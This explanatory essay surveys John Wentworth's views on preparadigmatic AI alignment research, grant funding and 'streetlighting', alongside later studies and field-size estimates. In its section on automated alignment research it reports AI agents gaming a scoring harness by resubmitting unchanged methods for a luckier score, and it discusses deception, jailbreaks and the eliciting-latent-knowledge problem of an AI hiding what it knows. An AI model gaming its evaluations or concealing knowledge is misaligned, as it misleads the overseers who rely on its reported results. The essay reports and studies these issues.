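# John Wentworth on preparadigmatic alignment research and streetlighting

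## What does Wentworth mean by a preparadigmatic field, and how does one get paid to work in it?

John Wentworth is an independent researcher in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He publishes mainly on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the field's informal discussion, and on its more technical sister site, the Alignment Forum. He has also written at length about the state of the field, which he thinks has no shared way of telling good work from bad. He also thinks that most newcomers start from the same few bad ideas, and that researchers and funders drift toward problems because they are easy, a habit he calls streetlighting.

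Wentworth worked as a data scientist until late 2018, tried several things over the following year, and received his first research grant in late 2019. He never went to graduate school. His main subject is natural abstraction, the idea that many different minds will form the same high-level concepts of the world. He described in the AXRP podcast interview *15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022) how he planned to use this idea to understand agency. His work belongs to agent foundations, the mathematical and conceptual study of what agents, goals and abstractions are. Most alignment researchers instead do prosaic alignment, which is mostly experimental work on AI built with today's machine-learning methods.

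### What the field lacks

The word "preparadigmatic" goes back to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. A paradigm, in his sense, is a field's shared problems, methods and standards for judging work, and a preparadigmatic field does not yet have one. Wentworth (2021) applies the term to alignment in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*. He writes that alignment researchers lack both answers and the right frames for thinking about the problems, and that finding those frames is a central part of the job.

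*The Plan* (2021), the first of Wentworth's yearly posts on his research strategy, describes what a frame would supply. Someone with the right frame knows which questions matter most, which approximations work, what is safe to ignore, and how to divide the problem into parts. Engineers who put a satellite into orbit know all of this and can trust it to hold for the next mission. Alignment researchers can make up answers too, but Wentworth thinks those answers probably won't generalise. An approximation that works for one class of neural network may fail for the next architecture, and nobody expects it to hold for a bacterium, which he thinks a real theory of agency should cover.

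His historical example is optics before Newton. In the passage he quotes from Kuhn, no writer could take a common body of belief for granted, so "each writer on physical optics felt forced to build his field anew". Each chose his own experiments because there was no standard set that everyone had to explain. In their books, these writers argued with rival schools about as much as they studied light. Wentworth says this "very much applies" to alignment.

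He put the point more bluntly in a comment under *Challenges with Breaking into MIRI-Style Research*, a LessWrong post about how hard it is to enter agent foundations. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long the main home of that work.) He wrote that nobody knows which frames to apply or which skills to teach, and that researchers share no foundations for communicating results or standards for evaluating them. If researchers simply picked some, they would probably pick wrong ones. He said most people who do this research think that most of the others "are going about it all wrong", and he expected any credibility from something like a published paper to be fake.

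Wentworth holds that nobody can currently prove that an approach to alignment will work or that it will fail, so researchers have to act on what looks likely. Experiments don't remove this uncertainty. He grants that anyone can devise a proxy measure of alignment and improve on it, but he sees no reason to think that this brings the real goal closer, just as no reasonable amount of work on a glider's range will get it to the moon. That leaves informal argument and intuition, which he asks researchers to trace back to their sources and explain. His own choices rest on the same kind of reasoning, because a preparadigmatic field has no agreed standard for judging whether an interpretability experiment or a theorem about abstraction counts as progress.

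Some alignment researchers doubt that Kuhn is much help here. His scheme rests on historical case studies and mostly concerns sciences that aim at discovery. Alignment aims to build a superintelligence that is good for humanity, so its researchers agree on their goal far more than early physicists did. That seems right, but people can share a goal and still have no common test for whether a given piece of work brings them closer to it. The lack of such a test is the part of Wentworth's claim that matters for funding.

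### The 2021 guide

Wentworth's guide presents the field's preparadigmatic state as a reason to join, though most people would see it as a reason to stay away. If the existing frames are probably inadequate, the field needs people who aren't committed to the strategies of senior researchers and established organisations, and self-employed researchers aren't. But they must also explain their choice of problem, their tools, the results they expect and their long-term vision, most of which textbooks would explain in a mature science.

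He tells newcomers to begin by reading, partly to learn which strategies others have already tried and abandoned, partly to pick up enough jargon to be understood. Then they should put to themselves two questions that he takes from the mathematician Richard Hamming. Hamming used to join the chemists at lunch at Bell Labs and ask what the important problems of their field were. After a week or so he asked which important problems they were working on, and eventually why they were at Bell Labs at all if their work was not important. (He had to find other company for lunch.) In Wentworth's version:

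- What are the most important problems in alignment?
- How are you going to solve them?

Wentworth says the most common mistake among people entering the field is having no model of its main bottlenecks, the problems that someone must solve before any plan for aligning AI can succeed. He guesses that a large majority of people who can answer both questions clearly get funding. He says clear answers are roughly sufficient for funding but not necessary, and he quotes another researcher who would never announce a major contribution and got into the field anyway.

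Wentworth also argues that only the process that led to choosing a strategy can make it correct, so arguments composed afterward don't help. He advises researchers to use a combination of knowledge that the rest of the field lacks, since an idea that needs only programming, some machine learning and the usual blogs has probably occurred to somebody already. His colleague Adam Shimi observed that people who set out in a direction "no one else has tried" mostly end up in the most obvious one. Wentworth draws on systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory.

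The practical part of the guide concerns one grantmaker, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which Wentworth then considered the best in the area. He summarises a rough model from Oliver Habryka, one of its managers, according to which a successful applicant for an alignment grant usually does one of these things:

1. writes an application that clearly shows an understanding of the alignment problem and a serious research strategy, which is rare;
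2. has a reference from someone the managers know and trust;
3. has public writing online, typically LessWrong posts and comments, that shows what the application would otherwise have to show.

Wentworth expected the third to be the main path for newcomers. He advised them to post their strategy and the intuitions behind it, putting examples before abstractions, and to ask experienced researchers directly for comments, because those researchers ignore most posts. The application is then a minor step. Habryka wished people would write it like an email to him explaining what they planned to do.

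In 2021, Wentworth was 29 and expected to make about $90,000 for the year. Each application took him about a day, and he got a decision in about a month.

### What the fund paid for, and what replaced it

LTFF published its reasons for funding Wentworth, so readers can compare them with his own account. The first grant, $30,000 in November 2019, was for a theory of abstraction tested against real-world systems. Habryka (2019) cited several strong testimonials from alignment researchers, the interest MIRI researchers showed in Wentworth's proposals at a summer programme, and his active posting on the Alignment Forum, where top researchers had engaged with him. Habryka called this forum activity one of the main reasons for the grant.

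In spring 2021 Wentworth received a second grant, of $35,000, for tools to test the natural abstraction hypothesis. According to EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021), four of the fund's six managers gave it the highest possible score, a fifth scored it lower and the sixth did not score it. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher then serving as a guest manager, wrote the explanation. He found the project exciting on his own view of the problem, but would have supported it even if he hadn't, because he thought researchers who have done good work should have "a sort of tenure" that lets them pursue ideas that others find unconvincing. He also cited the good opinion of MIRI researchers Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski. EA Funds' *December 2021* (2021) records that the managers later recommended that a private funder give Wentworth another $50,000, instead of paying it from LTFF donations. Wentworth did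 not itemise his $90,000, but the two awards of 2021 come to $85,000 if the private funder paid in full.

So Wentworth got his own money largely by the second and third routes on Habryka's list. Hubinger did judge the research favourably, but his tenure argument is explicitly a reason to fund someone without being persuaded by the research itself. That is a sensible policy in a field with no agreed standards. It also means that funders rely a good deal on past reputation where they would use standards in other fields.

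The guide described a fund short of good projects, but that changed quickly. The managers had switched from fixed rounds to rolling applications in 2021 (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, *July 2021*, 2021). Applications then rose from an average of 35 a month in the second half of that year to 90 a month in early 2023, and the managers raised their bar at the end of 2022 as money grew scarcer (Bergal, *April 2023*, 2023). Responses still took about a month, with a median of 29 days between January 2022 and April 2023. Excluding applications rejected at first reading, the managers accepted 54% in late 2021 (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues) and 50% over the following sixteen months. Including those rejections lowers the later figure to 37.4% (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues).

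Nobody can follow the guide exactly now, because LTFF closed in August 2026. It had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million since 2017, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026). Until it closed, it relied mainly on the judgement of part-time grantmakers who spent most of their time on research or running organisations. Its outgoing lead defended that approach in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), arguing that full-time grantmakers rarely develop deep enough models of any area to back promising but low-status ideas. The same post lists grants to individuals among those that had caused legal complications for the charity housing the fund. It also explains that the name had to be dropped because LTFF's track record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, which a new team would not inherit. A fund with written,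 transferable criteria for good research might have been easier to hand over.

Independent researchers now have two obvious places to apply. One is LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which is always open and typically gives between $10,000 and $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. It accepts individuals, though its launch announcement argues that the field is short of organisations, and it has not yet promised a response time. The other is Lightcone Commons, a platform that Habryka recently started. About three-quarters of LTFF's remaining money, some $2.8 million, was to go to existing applications and similar projects, primarily through this platform. Evaluators there rank the projects, and each funder decides which evaluators to defer to and how much. The method comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommended $34.33 million in its 2025 round,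 according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). That is about as much as LTFF gave away in nine years. Applying this way is a version of Habryka's second route, because an evaluator whom some funder trusts has to think well of the applicant's work.

### Whom the advice favours

Wentworth asks applicants to make their reasoning legible, that is, easy for an outsider such as a grantmaker to recognise as good. In practice this meant writing well for one forum, LessWrong. In a 2019 comment under *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest*, a reader puzzled by LTFF's choices listed the people he would most like to fund, including Wentworth and Hubinger. He had chosen people whose LessWrong posts and comments he found interesting, which he said was no surprise, since he had little access to private information. Judging by the fund's later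 judgment, he seems to have picked well, but he could not have listed a good researcher who did not post.

Wentworth defended these demands on newcomers in the thread on MIRI-style research. He argued that the job consists of working out one's own path and explaining one's own standards, so an entry route that requires both selects the right people. The post's author replied that some of the obstacles instead select for people with savings to live on or a home in the San Francisco Bay Area. Wentworth accepted that the pipeline could be better, but argued that copying the training routes of established sciences would not fix it, since the task is to teach people to build paradigms and he knew of nobody who had done that at scale. His third route needs neither a degree nor an introduction, which should count in its favour. It is harder to say whether it finds the best people, because the published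 reports describe only the applicants who won.

Another participant in the same thread wrote that one can do preparadigmatic research by finding what is wrong with somebody else's paradigm or by finding a useful new one. In his experience, almost all the MIRI-style work published and discussed on the forum was of the first kind, because social media rewards it more, and the result resembled "a bunch of crabs in a bucket". He had seen much less of this in academic-style papers. He advised newcomers to put their effort into building something rather than trying to maximise engagement on the forum, which is close to the reverse of Wentworth's advice. He offered no count of posts, so his account of the forum is one regular reader's impression, though the post's author agreed that there was too little collaboration. His account matches Kuhn's picture of opticians writing against one another. In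 that history, however, Newton drew on the schools' work for results that most of them could then adopt, and they did not argue their way to a consensus.

### The hope for a paradigm

Wentworth did not expect the field to stay preparadigmatic. In *The Plan* he forecast that alignment would acquire a general roadmap and toolset within about five years. This forecast was a "crucial load-bearing part" of his optimism. He gave his strategy a better than even chance of working in time, although his median guess put human-level AI only 10 to 15 years away. He thought a reliable way to measure abstractions might give the field its roadmap and toolset, much as the thermometer did for the study of heat. He was less sure that anyone else would adopt the result.

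A year later, in the 2022 update of *The Plan*, he was more hopeful and wrote that the general shape of a paradigm had tentatively become visible. He, Garrabrant and the theorist Paul Christiano had all arrived at roughly the same problem, how to identify the concepts inside a mind. Researchers who study the internals of neural networks seemed to be approaching it through experiments. He called such convergence a standard hallmark of a proto-paradigm. He guessed, with 40% confidence, that within one to two years the field would work primarily on decoding the internal language of neural networks.

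In the 2023 version of *The Plan*, Wentworth relies on a different argument. He says he looks for "robust bottlenecks", problems that stand in the way on many different paths, rather than optimising for any single plan. He argues that understanding abstraction is one. A researcher can keep working on a bottleneck like this whether or not the rest of the field joins in.

It did not join in, at least not as he had hoped. In December 2024, as the two years of his forecast ran out, Wentworth wrote that he had largely given up hope for a paradigm. Much of his optimism had come from that hope, and he now put the chance of a good outcome below 50%. He and his collaborator began to assume they would have to do more of the work themselves.

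## Why does he object to funding everyone who wants to try?

In 2022 alignment research was well funded, and people sometimes asked why funders didn't pay everyone who wanted to try. In *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas*, Wentworth (2022) considers a version of this proposal that borrows from venture capital. On this view, the best few researchers achieve more than all the others combined, and funders are not very good at identifying them in advance. Funders should therefore make many independent bets so that a few succeed.

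Wentworth lets the premises stand. His objection is that the bets do depend on one another, because most newcomers arrive with the same few bad ideas. Which idea they bring varies with their background:

- People from machine learning mostly propose training an AI to help align AI. It might interpret the internals of another AI, point out problems in another AI's plan, or help design an aligned one. Wentworth guesses that about 75% of these newcomers suggest some such variant first.
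- People who know less of the standard arguments propose training an AI on human feedback, or iterating until the problems go away.
- People with a bent for theory, or a background in older kinds of AI, reinvent inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what a person wants from what the person does. Some reinvent its cooperative variant, in which the two work together toward a goal that only the person knows at the start.

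His own first bad idea was of the cooperative kind. He worked it out in notes from about 2016 and 2017 and posted it in 2020. He calls the whole argument subjective and tentative, and the 75% is a guess from memory.

The following example, which is not Wentworth's, shows how much correlation between projects could matter. Suppose a funder backs 100 projects, each with a 1% chance of success. If they are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. Now suppose that 75 of them rest on one idea and have a 1% chance of all succeeding together, but otherwise all fail. The funder then has only 26 independent chances of success, and the chance of at least one success falls to 1 − 0.99<sup>26</sup>, or about 23%, of which the 75 matching grants contribute less than one percentage point.

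The average number of successes is one in both cases, so the correlation hurts only a funder who badly needs a first success and gains little from a seventy-fifth. That seems to describe alignment. The result also depends on the 75 projects all succeeding or failing together. If they divided into 15 distinct approaches, the funder would have 40 separate bets and about a 33% chance of at least one success.

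### The Path of Alignment Maturity

Wentworth's remedy is to get newcomers past their first idea sooner. His impression, from what he calls very limited data, is that most people take about five years to get from their first idea to something plausibly useful. He calls this the Path of Alignment Maturity, and he thinks people can shorten it dramatically by attacking their own plans. In one exercise, from a report on eliciting what an AI knows, a "builder" proposes a strategy, a "breaker" describes a case in which it would fail, and the builder tries again. A group can do much the same by looking for flaws in one another's plans. Having a second or third plan also helps, since people give up an idea more easily when they have another to move on to.

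He thinks people's backgrounds also affect how fast they progress. Philosophers seem to him to move unusually fast, and he expects people who have founded startups to move faster than people who have only worked at one big company. His own five or so years on problems close to agency saved him three or four years on the Path, which he admits would not have been worthwhile if speed were the only benefit. He expects slower progress from people who focus narrowly on the details of one approach. He guessed that this was a particular problem at Redwood Research and OpenAI, and less of one at Conjecture and DeepMind, where he believed researchers held more varied views.

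In summer 2022, Wentworth tried to speed up the progress of about a dozen new alignment researchers at MATS, a programme that pairs them with mentors. They argued over ideas in teams, and he encouraged them to change problems and strategies, which most did several times. They also spent two days building a mental model of Wentworth that could criticise their plans, an exercise called "train a shoulder John", and a third day doing the same with Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. Wentworth estimated that the programme saved the median participant about three years, because their project ideas seemed to him about as good as those of a typical person three years further along.

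That estimate is his impression, and he had no comparison group. He was also judging his own students. People who have spent days learning to anticipate his objections will tend to bring him projects that he objects to less, whether or not the projects are better. When asked how a planned research hub in Berlin could track its members' progress, he suggested watching how often they switched projects, but warned that this measure would stop working if people tried to score well on it. Switching does show that people are changing their minds, but they could be changing them for the worse.

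Radford Neal, a commenter under the post, worried that a mentor who explains why each proposal fails may sometimes be wrong, and that a newcomer used to accepting such dismissals won't find the flaw. He thought it easier to question a dismissal in a paper than one from a mentor in conversation. Wentworth answered that he gives his mentees very little feedback on the substance of their ideas, because he doesn't want them deferring to him, and that these exercises work best among peers. He had chosen the "shoulder John" framing to keep his opinions separate from theirs. He said that in several conversations a participant had answered his objection with "yup, that's what my John model said" and kept disagreeing. Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, suspected that too many people had trained a shoulder Yudkowsky and ended up thinking in a crude version of Yudkowsky's terms. Wentworth's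 anecdote is decent evidence that some of his participants kept their independence, but a peer group that has read the same essays could still miss an error that the essays share.

A commenter called Yitz pointed out that none of this answers the question about money. Yitz argued that flawed first ideas are no reason to withhold grants if people outgrow them by doing research full time, and thought Wentworth himself had matured on grant money. Wentworth replied that he had been most of the way along the Path before his first grant. He said he was mainly arguing for a different model, in which funders pay newcomers to get through the Path, with resources designed for that, instead of relying on them to mature as a side effect of doing research. He would therefore pay many beginners to learn, but wouldn't pay all of them to carry out their first proposals.

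Another commenter, David Manheim, said funders already did roughly this. He said almost anyone "at all promising" who wanted to work on alignment full time could get a few months of funding to learn, but someone interested only in one of the ideas on Wentworth's list would need a really great argument. A reader asked how to decide who is promising, and nobody in the thread answered.

### Are the ideas bad?

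In his post, Wentworth calls the ideas bad without saying why, though he gives reasons for some of them in a separate series, *Why Not Just...*. Evan Hubinger, who had written LTFF's case for Wentworth's second grant, disagreed that they were bad. He thought every variant of training an AI to help with alignment was a reasonable direction, although nobody yet knew how to make any of them work. He saw the problem as newcomers presenting "entire research topics unto themselves" as solutions. Wentworth did not reply to him in the thread.

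If Hubinger is right, people's approaches are less correlated than their first proposals suggest. Two people who both want to train an AI to criticise plans may do quite different work, as in the version of the calculation with 15 approaches. One reader realised that his research ideas were only topics after someone played "shoulder John" with him at a conference, an experience that fits both views. Hubinger would advise such a person to pick an open problem within the topic. Wentworth would rather they found out why the plan fails, and expects most would then move on.

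Other commenters doubted that anyone could know which ideas will fail. One worried that researchers abandon ideas because they aren't guaranteed to work, when perhaps no idea ever is. Wentworth answered that a new domain always brings surprises, so a plan that can't survive the first one will fail. He said that when a critic points out that a plan breaks in case X, the newcomer tends to reply that X is unlikely, and overlooks how many other cases resemble X. Wentworth also thought people ask for an official experiment when they already have plenty of evidence from similar situations that is just harder to present.

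Quintin Pope, another researcher in the thread, replied that reasoning correctly is nearly impossible without experiments and hard even with them. He thought the field dismissed useful ideas too quickly and often for the wrong reasons. His example was rewarding an AI for making its user smile, which he agreed was a terrible idea that would probably fail, but he said nobody had given a clear, mechanistic reason why it must. Wentworth answered that such proof isn't available in a preparadigmatic field. He thought most people should drop whatever looks unlikely to work, with perhaps one or two continuing so that not everyone makes the same bet. This advice is reasonable for researchers who can accurately judge what is unlikely to work, but Pope's complaint was that they had no good way to check their judgment.

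### A test of the most common idea

Four years later, researchers can check at least part of the idea that Wentworth finds most common. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten known faults of language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users against the truth) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards). The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on small open models with roughly two to seven billion parameters.

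Five agents worked on each fault in parallel. An agent read a survey of the literature, proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any result, trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip and received a score. It then tried again, for up to 48 hours. For each of three to five safety tests, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed:

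closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, so it was zero if the model failed to improve on even one test. The researchers also threw out any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

On all ten faults, the agents' best method beat the untrained model on a further test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and on almost every fault they also appeared in open-ended conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Twenty-eight researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, had up to eight hours each to devise a method. Their ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on every one, after 6.4 hours on average. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

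Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The humans submitted one idea and could not revise it, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it benefits from luck. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of their 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. The researchers excluded those attempts from the reported results.

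The agents' proposals were correlated in the way Wentworth complains about. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and on power seeking, 95% used one family of techniques. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the dominant literature. Yet scores kept rising while the variety of proposals stayed flat or shrank slightly, and agents that explored more widely did no better. On two faults, the agents dropped their usual technique once another scored higher. Similar starting points matter much less when a researcher learns within the hour that an idea has failed. Wentworth thinks newcomers need years because they don't get a score like this.

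In another experiment, the weaker model trained the stronger one, which is closer to what AI companies may eventually need. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours devising training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The model trained on this data scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model, which received Anthropic's full training.

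These results make it hard to keep calling the idea simply bad. An AI can do useful alignment work on faults that people can already measure, and a newcomer who proposed this in 2022 was early. Wentworth has a stronger argument in his older point that improving a proxy measure may bring the real goal no closer. Chen and colleagues concede that their tests are only proxies, that they did not check whether the gains survive heavy further training, and that agents have nothing to improve against when a fault has no test. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, likewise argues that AI can take over tasks with a numerical score while people still decide which numbers are worth raising. For example, it is hard to measure numerically whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

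In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe how that harder work could go wrong even if the AI isn't sabotaging it. Some alignment tasks are too vague for people to supervise well. Automated research on them could look convincing but contain a critical error that neither the humans nor the AI notices. Developers would then believe they had aligned the next system when they hadn't. An AI that failed to find a solution would be less dangerous, since everyone would know it had failed.

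### How well can people and models pick good proposals?

The venture-capital case also assumes that funders can't tell the good projects from the rest. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides some data on this. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for experimental safety research, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

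Before the discussions, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Discussion alone did not help, since agreement with researchers outside the discussion was 49% afterwards. It reached 68% only for judgements that a researcher still held with strong confidence after discussion, which were fewer than a fifth of the total. For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only these judgements, and only where the two scores differed by at least two points. That left 92 pairs, on which they estimate that other researchers agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time. This estimate covers cases in which one researcher saw a clear winner, so it is of little use for judging agreement on the close calls that a grantmaker also has to make.

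In the recorded discussions, 17% of the disagreements arose because one of the researchers had misread the proposal. Another 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and 21% from different ways of weighing importance, tractability and novelty. A paradigm would settle many disagreements of the last two kinds, so the figures lend some support to Wentworth's description of the field.

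The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time, and most others did about as well as chance. This was partly because models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although the instructions told them not to. In their summary on Anthropic's research blog, Baig, Joren and Benton report that Fable 5 reached 69% on pairs of proposals written for different questions. They put the uncertainty on each model's score at roughly ten percentage points either way, so even the lowest score, about 41%, could come from guessing rather than a preference for worse research.

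In the forum discussion of *TASTE*, one reader worked out that the human judges had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that either the judges or the models had given a considered opinion. Another objected that only the humans could talk to one another. One of the benchmark's creators agreed it would be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. A creator also expected models to get much better at judging research with measurable results, but was unsure how far that skill would carry over to research without them.

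TASTE has no such results to check against, because nobody carried out the 135 proposals. Baig and colleagues say that on the hardest questions human judgement has to serve as the truth. A high score therefore means agreement with experts, who may all be wrong. Before Newton, two opticians of the same school would presumably have agreed about which experiments were worth doing. All ten judges came from MATS or Constellation, an AI safety research centre, so they may share assumptions that researchers elsewhere would reject.

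The 53% is probably the most useful number for someone deciding whom to fund. If a single reviewer's first reading is of so little use, the venture capitalists are right that funders should be modest about their ability to pick winners. A grantmaker can presumably still reject the weakest applications with some confidence, because real applications must vary more in quality than these proposals, which one model wrote and which had already been through several rounds of filtering. A funder who takes both this evidence and Wentworth's argument seriously would spread the money widely among the rest, but would first check how many applicants are proposing the same thing.

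## Why does he say the field searches under the streetlight?

In December 2024 Wentworth published *The Field of AI Alignment: A Postmortem, and What To Do About It*. It opens with the old joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight, because that is where the light is. Wentworth thinks most alignment researchers similarly pick problems on which progress is easy and neglect the bottlenecks.

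He takes that claim as given in the postmortem and refers doubters to his *Why Not Just...* series, to Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster, and to an essay by Nate Soares of MIRI on how various plans miss the hard parts. He says that answering every researcher's defence of their own work would take hundreds of pages, and he apologises to the people he is being unfair to. Many of his readers don't think the field is searching under the streetlight, but they may still find his explanation useful, because its main mechanism would operate whether or not he is right about the research.

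### Alice and Bob

Wentworth imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob, who each get a few months of funding. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. The Alignment Research Center posed the problem in 2021 with the example of an AI guarding a diamond that people watch through a camera. If a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the lens, the AI may know that the diamond is gone while people see nothing wrong. Rewarding the AI for correct answers doesn't obviously help, because an AI that reports what it knows and one that reports what a person at the camera would believe give the same answers in every case people can check, so training rewards both equally.

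Bob works on debate, in which two AIs argue for different answers and a human judge picks the winner. Proponents hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose, so the honest AI wins even on questions the judge couldn't settle alone. Unlike Alice, Bob can start at once, with existing models and easy questions.

After a few months, Alice understands why ELK is hard, correctly sees that she isn't making progress on it, and moves to technical governance. Bob has some small but tangible results and carries on. Wentworth thinks Bob is no closer to solving any bottleneck. But a funder can easily see that Bob has results and has trouble judging whether they matter, so Bob gets the next grant.

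This could change a field quickly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 people start on hard problems and 100 on easy ones, and that funders renew 20% of the first group and 80% of the second in each round.

| Renewal rounds | On hard problems | On easy problems | Share on easy problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 | 20 | 80 | 80% |
| 2 | 4 | 64 | 94% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 51.2 | 98% |

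A real field also takes in newcomers. If another 100 of each kind arrive every round, the easy share settles at 80% overall, but at 94% among people who have had at least one renewal. These people are the most likely to mentor newcomers and review their applications.

This calculation ignores the value of the easy work. If Bob's project is what the world needs, the same 98% still end up on projects like his. Wentworth concedes this, and says the easy things may be the right things to work on. A lopsided field is therefore not evidence that researchers have chosen badly.

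In his 2021 guide, Wentworth told newcomers that they would probably get funded if they had clear answers about which problems matter and how to solve them. The two accounts are consistent if funders award the first grant for clear reasoning and the next for visible results. Alice may well have written the better application. Wentworth's own second grant fits this explanation less well, since Hubinger defended it partly as a kind of tenure.

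One commenter thought the example was unfair to both research topics. He wrote that the known objections to ELK and debate concern the worst case, and that nobody has shown they rule out a patchwork of partial solutions. He thought researchers too often stop at the first apparent obstacle. If he is right, Alice gave up too soon, but that doesn't change how the funder behaves.

### What companies want to hear

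Wentworth describes a special case of selection inside AI companies. A chief executive called Sam wants to win the race to human-level AI and also needs a safety strategy. He consults two thinkers called Eliezer and Paul. Eliezer believes alignment is so hard that racing is out of the question. Paul's views, if one squints, might sometimes permit it. Sam adopts Paul's views, and the version that spreads through his company is friendlier to racing than anything Paul believes. (Wentworth says he chose the names "for no particular reason", but few readers will fail to think of Sam Altman, Yudkowsky and Christiano.)

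Wentworth offers no documents or interviews to support this story, but it fits the largest approach in Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey of the field. That approach, which most of the industry funds, is iterative alignment, in which developers adjust a model by training on its outputs. The review lists its assumptions, including that progress is generally smooth, that the relevant capabilities are harder to achieve than alignment, and that a model would find it hard to deceive people at the first attempt. A company that believes all this can keep building stronger models and fix faults along the way. Companies might have chosen these assumptions because they are convenient, but they might instead have been persuaded by the evidence, and the assumptions alone don't show which.

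### Flinching away

Wentworth thinks selection is only part of the explanation, because newcomers also drift toward easy problems before any funder has judged them. His third character, Carol, starts on ELK and notices that an AI could tamper with the sensors people rely on. She wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors. Wentworth says this is the first time she has thought about the core of ELK. Within seconds she sees no way to begin, flinches, and goes back to something easier.

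Carol may justify her work afterwards by adding an assumption that simplifies the problem, saying that an easier version is still useful progress, or hoping that near-term AIs will solve the rest. Wentworth thinks that most often she doesn't think about justifying it, because the people around her treat her work as useful. He sees little point in arguing with her, since she would only find another justification.

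Zach Stein-Perlman, an AI safety researcher, asked whether this happens. He thought people gain standing by pointing out new difficulties. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, formerly of MIRI, answered "Yes, absolutely" and recalled that five years earlier people had said fairly openly that they needed to eat and that the real problems were too hard. Another participant, who had met between 100 and 200 people in AI safety over about two years, said the vast majority did tractable, comfortable work. Stein-Perlman accepted that people sometimes choose problems largely because they are tractable, but not that they were flinching or dishonest. He estimated that about 90% of the alignment researchers he knew were doing work that looked good in terms of the main problem, citing Redwood Research, METR and the Alignment Research Center as examples.

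Each of them was describing his own acquaintances, and Stein-Perlman allowed that academia or MATS might be different. Such reports also can't show whether someone flinched or made a considered decision. Someone who thinks hard about ELK for a month and decides they have nothing to contribute may end up on the same project as Carol.

Stein-Perlman also thought that if Wentworth were right, he should be able to convince Stein-Perlman's friends that their research was doomed, and he was pretty sure Wentworth couldn't. Wentworth's theory can explain this, since it holds that people who flinch always find a justification. Stein-Perlman granted that this might explain why people defend their own projects, but he found it much more surprising that they would resist valid arguments against every kind of useless work.

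Benson-Tilsen replied that one distorted belief can hide the flaws in many plans. Someone attached to the idea of confining an AI may come to deny that an AI could ever be vastly more capable than people, and so also miss the flaw in releasing it in stages. In Wentworth's experience, though, the people he talks to often accept that their approach falls far short but insist the research is still valuable as one part of a larger solution or as a step toward something better.

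That belief may be true, but it is the point in dispute. If Wentworth treats agreement with him as insight and disagreement as flinching, no conversation with a researcher can count as evidence against his theory. The theory would be easier to test if he made a different prediction, such as that people who find a workable first step on ELK stop defending the easier projects.

Other people use this kind of explanation too, sometimes against Wentworth. One commenter rewrote the Sam story about a researcher named John, who chooses "provocative dismissal" as his blogging strategy because it spares him from studying the work he dismisses. In another discussion, Benson-Tilsen said nearly the whole field had been streetlighting since about 2004, including the agent foundations team he had worked on. He thought its members had picked small formal pieces of large philosophical problems because they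 could make progress on them. Someone who had worked on decision theory asked why anyone should believe Benson-Tilsen's preferred direction was better, since he had failed to persuade his own colleagues. Agent foundations is the kind of work Wentworth wants more of, so even people who agree that the field is streetlighting disagree about who is doing it.

### How many people work on what

The imbalance is real, whatever its cause. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts 604 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in technical AI safety, at 67 active organisations. Only eight of those FTEs (1.3%) are in agent foundations: five at Dovetail Research, two at CORAL and one at Orthogonal. The list omits Wentworth and most other independent researchers, but even if agent foundations had five times as many FTEs, its share would be below 7%.

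Arb Research estimates staff by research agenda instead, and its page on *Natural abstractions* covers Wentworth's own subject.

| Agenda | Estimated FTEs |
|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | over 500 |
| Safeguards that block harmful behaviour while a model runs | over 100 |
| Monitoring concepts inside a model | 50–100 |
| Control: getting useful work from an AI that may be hostile | 5–50 |
| Scientist AI: powerful models that don't act as agents | 1–10 |
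| Natural abstractions | 1–10 |

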